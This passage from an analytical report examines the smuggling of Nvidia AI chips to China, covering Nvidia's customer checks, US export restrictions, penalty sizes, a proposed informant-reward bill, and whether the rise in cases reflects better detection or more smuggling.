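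Nvidia says it will continue its own checks after shipment. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report by The Information that Nvidia has also begun asking neoclouds for lists of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before allocating chips. Nvidia can take chips back if the data centre meant to house them falls behind schedule, which would make it harder for a provider to explain away thousands of uninstalled servers. But a provider that installed two-thirds of its chips and diverted the rest could submit a list of mostly real customers.

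The US government has also tightened its checks on buyers. In June 2026 it issued guidance on Chinese firms that buy chips through foreign subsidiaries, after officials grew worried that some had obtained Nvidia Blackwell chips this way (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). In November the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian companies as federal investigators looked into rerouted chips, according to Nash (2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*). A restriction stops open sales to the named company, but its owners can set up a new one.

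Export-control cases led to nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026. Two settlements probably account for more than 90% of that. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, agreed to pay over $140 million in July 2025, and the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million in February 2026. Neither case was about smuggled AI chips. Unlike a large American company, a shell company in Kuala Lumpur may have no assets to seize or reputation to protect.

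BIS can fine an offender up to twice the value of a transaction, or $650,000 for a server that costs $325,000. Smugglers share a margin of about $160,000 on such a server at mid-2025 prices, so the maximum fine would cancel the profit only if they expected to pay it about a quarter of the time. Epoch AI's median detection rate is about the same, but it counts chips that anyone finds out about, and many of the people involved live where American authorities can't collect a fine. Prison is a stronger threat to people those authorities can reach.

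Rewards for informants could partly make up for the shortage of inspectors. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a BIS programme to reward people who report violations (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*). A House committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025), but it is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence package.

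A programme that rewards informants suits large smuggling schemes because they involve many people. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers to help stage the August 2025 audit, and any of them might have become suspicious about unpacking servers that didn't work. The American securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. At those rates, a tip leading to a $10 million penalty would earn $1 million to $3 million, far more than a warehouse worker could expect to be paid for staying quiet. But if BIS collected nothing because the smugglers were in Shenzhen, the informant would get nothing. A fixed payment for each recovered or confirmed chip would avoid this problem.

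### Better detection or more smuggling?

The number of chips in known cases could double because smugglers moved twice as many or because investigators found twice the share. The surge of cases in 2026 alone doesn't show whether smuggling grew or detection improved.

The timing of the cases suggests that detection has improved, since most of the large cases of 2026 concern earlier shipments. The Super Micro indictment came about ten months after the alleged rush of servers in spring 2025, and Greg Lui was arrested roughly two years after most of the payments to EarthMade that prosecutors describe. Prosecutors charged Shao two months after Sun pleaded guilty, though they have not said whether Sun's cooperation led to the charges. The seizure in Malaysia and the indictments in Taiwan suggest that other governments are also looking harder.

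Smuggling may well have grown too. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is about two-thirds higher than its estimate for 2024, although both rest partly on the cases themselves. Malaysian and Chinese trade records, which don't depend on prosecutors, support the view that smuggling was large-scale over the two years. There is much less evidence either way for 2026. China received few H200s and no legal Blackwells, so demand for smuggled chips probably stayed high, but investigators may not uncover this year's largest schemes until 2027 or 2028. Jensen Huang, who said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, acknowledged to the Senate on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

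BIS could estimate the share of exported servers that are missing by inspecting a random sample in addition to the servers it already suspects were diverted. If 15 of 300 randomly chosen servers could not be found or failed to sign a message, the true share missing would probably be between 3% and 8%. Repeating the random inspections each year would show whether that share was rising, regardless of how many cases prosecutors brought.
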